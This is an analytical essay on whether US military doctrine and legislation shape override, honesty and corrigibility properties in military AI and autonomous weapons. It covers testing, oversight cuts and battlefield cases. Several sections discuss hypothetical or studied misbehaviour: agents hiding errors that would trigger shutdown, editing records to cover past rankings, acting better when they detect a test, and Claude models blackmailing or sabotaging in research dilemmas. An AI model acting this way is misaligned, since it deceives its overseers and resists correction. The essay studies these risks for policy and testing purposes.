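Being able to deactivate a system is related to the system accepting correction, which researchers call corrigibility. For the loitering munition the two are nearly the same, because it has a receiver and a fixed routine for the "abort" command. The ranking agent is harder to judge, because it writes some of the reports its supervisors rely on. As with a planning agent that delays its reports, testing that the off switch works doesn't show that the agent will leave the switch alone or report the mistakes that would lead someone to press it. Testers could learn more by running simulated missions in which an accurate report would lead to a shutdown and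 counting how often the agent omits something important.

The HALO Act comes closest to regulating this disposition. It would require limits on a system's actions, targets and area that the system "may not expand or modify without explicit human authorization". An agent that gave itself access to another database would break this rule even if its off switch worked. But the rule would apply only to software that counts as part of a weapon.

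Coons and Reed would make part of the override requirement temporary. The *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) from Senator Coons's office describes a manual override that remains mandatory until AI systems are about as reliable as crewed ones. The bill's text has a related exemption for weapons that no human continuously monitors. The Secretary would have to find the weapon safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, and Congress's defense committees would have 30 days to object. Relaxing oversight as reliability improves is reasonable for ordinary malfunctions, which become less common. It is riskier for a system that has learned the wrong objective, because the system could perform well for years before it met a situation where the difference mattered.

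Steerability is related to pursuing the given objective, but a steerable agent may also pursue a different one. Suppose officers tell the ranking agent to place fuel trucks above tanks, and it reorders its list. The agent is steerable in NSPM-11's sense. But if its training rewarded it each time an officer approved a target, it may have learned to favor targets that look easy to approve, and it could keep doing so whether officers rank fuel trucks or tanks first.

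The White House's definition of steerability doesn't specify whose objectives count, but NSPM-11 elsewhere requires the update of Directive 3000.09 to promote AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum defines the chain of command as the properly designated people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". This definition resembles the alignment researchers' idea of legitimate principals.

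Testing in realistic conditions checks a system's robustness. Senator Kelly's U.S. Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, would add an independent team that tries to defeat an autonomous weapon by jamming and deceiving it, and would require new tests after any significant software update. These tests are good at finding failures of skill, such as a camera that mistakes a tractor for a tank, but they could miss a language model that detects an artificial scenario and behaves better than it would in real use.

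Robust performance also doesn't guarantee that a system keeps the right objective. A munition that continues to hunt after its link fails and its targets scatter is robust in the memorandum's sense, even though the officer who launched it might have wanted it to stop.

### What few or none of the texts require

None of the American texts in the table appears to require a model to report honestly on its own actions, though several come close. Directive 3000.09 requires "transparent feedback on system status". The HALO Act would add timely feedback on the quality and sufficiency of the data a weapon relies on, and Kelly's bill would require information about its "decision logic". A drone that reported a working link after losing it would not meet these standards. But the ranking agent could alter an entry in a target database to make its earlier ranking look correct, and omit this from its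 summary, while its status display remained accurate. The January strategy calls for truthful answers, but it addresses ideological bias rather than a model's account of its own conduct. Much of this wording comes from rules for missiles, which don't write reports, and that is probably one reason for the gap.

The duties to report misbehavior fall on people and companies. Kelly's bill would protect operators who raise concerns about a system's reliability, and the Senate committee's bill would require large contractors to disclose deceptive behavior they find in their models. Neither provision would make honesty a condition for buying a model.

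The American texts also do not explicitly prohibit a system from resisting shutdown. The closest provision is the Senate committee's disclosure requirement, which covers "evasion of safeguards". The texts do not require a model to behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching, but Directive 3000.09 and the bill by Coons and Reed both require monitoring after fielding, which could reveal a difference.

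Directive 3000.09 partly covers asking for guidance. It lets a weapon that can't stay within its limits seek more input, but it doesn't require a system to ask when an order is ambiguous.

The texts also don't require an AI system to refuse an unlawful order. Kelly's bill would require systems to operate consistently with the law, as far as practicable. The HALO Act would make a weapon wait for a commander's review before "taking actions contravening applicable law", which implies that the commander might approve them. A supplier that added refusals on its own initiative would have to make them very precise, because a refusal meant for unlawful orders could also block lawful ones, and the January strategy opposes limits on lawful uses.

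## Whether doctrine changes what developers build

A military document can describe exactly the behavior that engineers later build without being the reason they built it. A company might add a stop command to a drone because Directive 3000.09 calls for one, because pilots refuse to fly beside a drone without one, or because a test range requires one for takeoff. The table lists evidence that would help separate these causes.

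| Evidence | Example | Rival explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| A company changes a design to meet a text | Engineers add an approval step after reading the directive | Customers had already asked for the step |
| A buyer refuses a product for failing a text | Testers reject a drone that takes four seconds to obey a stop command | The drone also cost too much |
| A product has a feature in one market only | One country's version asks permission to fire, and another's doesn't | The two countries face different enemies |

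Much of the evidence on whether doctrine changes what developers build would stay private even if there were plenty of it, because companies rarely explain their design decisions in public and losing bidders have little reason to disclose why they lost.

Some public cases come close to showing that doctrine changes what developers build, though they mostly involve texts about something other than human control. Collins and Shield AI make mission software that works through the standard interfaces the Air Force requires of every vendor. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic after the company rejected "all lawful uses", so a supplier can lose a customer over wording. But the Pentagon made that demand before the January strategy, which suggests that officials were already applying the policy when it was written into the strategy.

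Anthropic's Claude also differed between markets, as only the commercial version had separate software that could intervene against harmful activity. That difference predates the strategy too, and the needs of classified networks more likely explain it.

### Drones that could do more alone

Official limits may have held back Anduril's Altius drones. According to Just Security, an Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, but an operator reportedly has to approve each attack. CBS News described Anduril's machines in general as able to identify, select and eliminate a target without an operator.

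Directive 3000.09 could have influenced Anduril's design, since the company was founded in 2017, five years after the directive's first version. Semi-autonomous weapons skip the senior review, which gives a company a commercial reason to include an approval step. But the directive doesn't require that step, and the reports describe how crews use the drone without establishing why Anduril designed it that way.

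Technical weakness is another possible reason. Just Security points out that military limits on autonomy often come from problems such as hacking and unexpected interactions with the environment. A commander who doubts that the software can tell a tank from a tractor will want to approve each attack, even if the directive does not require it.

Pilots also have their own reasons to want human control, such as the risk of friendly fire, which would worry them even without a directive. At a public event, someone asked how Anduril would keep its uncrewed fighters from attacking friendly aircraft. A company official answered that a "human on the loop" would make the final decisions on targets, according to Aerospace America's *Anduril Industries Talks Autonomy, Fury's History-Making Flight and What Comes Next*. The answer confuses two arrangements, because a person who makes the final decision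 on each target is in the loop.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sneak Peek* describes a demonstration of Anduril's Lattice software in which mission planners could mark out an area for drones to patrol and set them to require permission before engaging. When a simulated aircraft entered a no-fly zone, the software requested authorization, and an engineer gave it by voice.

A company can build such a setting once and let each customer choose, so official limits could influence the product without reducing what it can do. The American and export versions would then have the same hardware, and any difference would be in the settings. American buyers have a reason to want the autonomous setting removed, because keeping it could end the weapon's exemption from senior review. If Anduril removed the setting for the Pentagon and kept it for other customers, that would be strong evidence that the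 directive had changed a product.

Older weapons are a reason not to credit the directive too much. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition from the American company AeroVironment, could keep pursuing a selected target after losing their link to the operator, but operators largely piloted them until the final dive. That design fits the semi-autonomous category well, but a company that didn't yet trust its software with the rest of the flight might have chosen it without the directive. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, about 20 years before the Pentagon had a policy on such weapons.

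### What the war in Ukraine demanded

The main rival explanation is that combat and suppliers create the demand and official texts catch up later. Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management software, supports this explanation. According to CSIS, Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers made to show soldiers in the Donbas what was in front of them. It grew one application at a time as the war required, with tools to keep drones out of one another's way, tell friend from foe and analyze live video with AI. Only after it was working did developers make it compatible with NATO standards and connect it to a Polish artillery system. The NATO standards therefore changed a product that already existed.

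Russia's experience was similar. Its drone units use Glaz/Groza, a civilian-driven system that grew out of demand at the front, and Moscow has effectively shelved a 20-year-old system designed from the top down.

The Pentagon started with a concept, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, meant to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services. The concept led companies to build systems, but not the single network it described, because each service pursued its own version. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a formal program and, in effect, the backbone of the concept. In May the Army held a "Right to Integrate" sprint with suppliers to get their systems to exchange data. CSIS wants the Pentagon to learn from Ukraine's approach, so it may have picked examples that suit its argument, but the order of events in Delta's case is fairly clear.

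Delta is weaker evidence about human control. Soldiers needed a shared map and a way to avoid shooting their own side, and they got both. They have less reason to ask for an audit log or a limit on what software may target, because these mostly protect other people. If nobody at the front asks for such features, the requirement probably has to come from an official text or the developer.

Russia's V2U drone shows how combat creates pressure for less human control. Ukrainian intelligence reported that Russia deployed the drone in February 2025, and it reportedly needs no operator or radio link. Most drones crash or drift off course when jamming cuts their link, and a typical strike by one small drone takes three to six people. A drone that needs neither a link nor a large crew is therefore attractive even if no strategist has written about it. Neither CSIS nor Just Security traces V2U to a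 Russian doctrinal text, but one may exist, so it is unclear whether the drone or the doctrine came first.

Ukraine faces jamming too, yet the AI functions that CSIS describes as routine on its drones are narrower, such as recognizing targets and helping with navigation. If jamming alone determined what developers build, the two sides would have similar drones. CSIS describes Russia as "unburdened" by the West's ethical and regulatory limits, which would make those limits part of the cause. But Russia may also tolerate more mistaken attacks, or its engineers may have had different parts and skills. The comparison is also shaky because CSIS writes in one place that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

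Official texts therefore seem to have less influence than combat and suppliers on which capabilities exist, but more on how a buyer configures them and which standards they must meet.

### Who runs the trials

A requirement that a drone obey a stop command within two seconds has no effect unless someone tests whether the drone does so. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees such tests for the weapons on the office's list. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over poor testing, including one over M16 rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam.

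In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) explained that some of the office's functions were redundant and slowed the delivery of weapons. Hegseth expected the cuts to save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The plan cut the testing office's budget by almost 80%, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

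Accounts of how many people worked there before the cuts differ. The letter, which draws on work by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, gives 126 authorized civilian positions. Breaking Defense reported that the office had filled 106 of them. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) counted 94 employees, and the positions listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89. All four put the number after the cuts at 30 civilians. GAO's list shows a partial recovery to 45 positions by January 2026, which the letter leaves out.

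The office oversaw 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025, though GAO found that several factors contributed to the drop. The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programs to cover, programs outside their expertise, or both. They also feared that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". When a support contract stopped, they had trouble getting test data for about two months.

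Oversight is thinnest on the middle tier of acquisition, a route for fielding equipment quickly. In February 2026 the oversight list kept by the Pentagon's chief tester's office included only 15 of roughly 110 such programs. The office's staff warned that the services could use this route to avoid legally required tests, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Directive 3000.09 requires testing however the Pentagon buys a weapon, but for most middle-tier programs the office doesn't check whether the service tested properly.

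Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without making weapons less safe, since the services still run their own tests. Their argument is plausible for ordinary faults, because the Army doesn't want a gun that jams. It is less convincing for a control that makes a weapon slower or more expensive, since a service in a hurry has less reason to look hard for problems with that control.

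Override failures may also be rare, so finding them can take many trials. If a stop command fails once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who runs 100 trials has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures. A 95% chance of seeing at least one takes about 3,000 trials. Someone has to insist on the larger test, and an official with too many unfamiliar programs is less likely to do so.

The office that the Pentagon chose in 2022 to oversee responsible use of AI is also short-staffed. It had filled three of its 10 positions by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The Senate committee's bill would give the shrunken test office more work on autonomous weapons.

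By the end of July 2026, the Pentagon had also removed the test office's unclassified annual reports from its website. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that the Pentagon defended the cuts to the office as a way to save money. The reports described serious faults in major weapons, so removing them makes it harder for outsiders to learn whether a product has failed a requirement on human control.

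### Can developers deliver what the texts ask for?

A stop button is ordinary engineering, but it is much harder to build a language model that still accepts being stopped in a situation its developer never tested. The best public evidence comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which tested older Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could get its way through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The paper then compared ways of training one of the models, Claude Sonnet 4, to behave better. The amounts of text are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

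| Extra training | Rate of misbehavior in the dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| 85 million tokens of those examples with reasons | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of an AI advising people on their own dilemmas | About 1% |

The advice resembled the test least, and training on it was by far the most efficient. It also gave the best results on a broader automated audit. Training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misbehavior on audits that the researchers had held back. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such near-copies, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

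This is a problem for any armed force that writes an alignment property into a contract with a fixed test. Suppose the test has 200 scenarios in which an honest report would lead to a planning agent's shutdown. A supplier that knows the scenarios can train on similar ones until the agent passes, and the agent may still hide mistakes elsewhere. The buyer would be worse off because the test would no longer reveal the fault. Keeping the test data separate from the contractor's training data, as the Pentagon's test manual requires, won't help much if the hidden scenarios resemble the training ones.

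Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A headquarters that gives its agent a call sign should therefore test the agent under that call sign.

The researchers also trained a model on texts about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about AIs behaving well, which cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of such training lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical later training could adopt different values if they had first learned from different specifications. A developer could in principle train a military model on a clear account of who may give it orders and why. But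 a 19% blackmail rate is still far too high, and a vague document would probably be poor training material.

Results are more encouraging where researchers can measure a failure well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents invented training methods to reduce 10 such failures, including deception. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against, in longer audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours. The agents worked against several benchmarks at once, which may have made it harder to succeed by exploiting the quirks of one test. A buyer could likewise use several different tests of the same property.

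Lindsey (2026) was less optimistic in December in *Interpretability team priorities update*, which describes the plans of the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models. He thinks alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only a narrow range of situations. He also expects problems to become harder to catch by reading what a model writes. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If an armed force stores a model's written reasoning to meet a traceability requirement, the record may leave out more with each new model.

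All of this research comes from Anthropic or its fellows program, and the dilemmas in Kutasov and colleagues' tests were not military. The research suggests that developers can reduce a specific fault that a buyer knows how to measure, but they can't yet promise that a model will accept correction in every situation.

### Do operators use the override?

An override also fails if the operator sees no reason to use it. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence. It may have contributed to the Patriot crew's attack on the British Tornado in 2003, but the crew also had little evidence that the symbol on their display was wrong.

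To measure this tendency, testers would have to study the crew and the machine together, because testing the stop command alone can't measure it. For example, they could give 20 crews 100 simulated alerts each. Ten of the alerts would be for friendly aircraft that the software labels as hostile, with enough other evidence on the display to reveal the mistake. Half of the crews would see the software's labels and half would see only the sensor data. If the crews with labels held fire on three of the ten friendly aircraft and the others on eight, the labels would be making the crews worse at their job even though the stop command worked every time.

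Developers can help operators check a recommendation by showing the evidence first, or by prompting them to state the reason for an attack. A spoken approval like the one in Anduril's demonstration is convenient in a fight because it takes about a second, but it doesn't show that the operator checked anything.

Doctrine in the strict sense may be more useful for guiding how armed forces use AI than for shaping what developers build, because it is written for the users. It could advise commanders to limit how many targets one officer approves in an hour, or to have a second person check any target the software identified from a single sensor.

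### Is doctrine a good way to get alignment properties?

One reason to think doctrine changes what developers build is that armed forces want machines that obey the right people, stay within limits and report accurately, because a weapon that doesn't is dangerous to its own side. They also spend a lot of money, and the Air Force's interface standard shows that companies will design their products to fit a document when the buyer makes it a firm requirement. A company that has built an approval setting or a log for the Pentagon can then offer it to all its customers. Doctrine can also change how soldiers use a system, which a developer can't do alone. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could bring doctrine and development closer together if it both writes doctrine and buys equipment.

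The case against it is that military demand covers only part of what alignment researchers want, and could work against the rest. A commander needs a system that follows orders, and the January strategy treats a supplier's limits on lawful uses as an obstacle. An armed force could get an obedient model that still hides its mistakes, particularly if the contract rewards speed and the model can easily learn to pass the test. The research on training also suggests that the most useful improvements come from developers looking for faults that no customer has specified. Anthropic changed its safety training because its own assessment of Claude 4 found problems, not to meet a military requirement. An armed force can also relax its own rules under pressure, and Russia's willingness to field V2U suggests that other forces might.

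Doctrine seems less likely to change dispositions such as honesty and accepting correction, because a contract can specify a test score but not the trait itself. It is more likely to change stop commands, logs, and limits on time and area, because testers can check each of these and a supplier can fail the test. Even this effect depends on the Pentagon keeping enough independent testers to run the trials.
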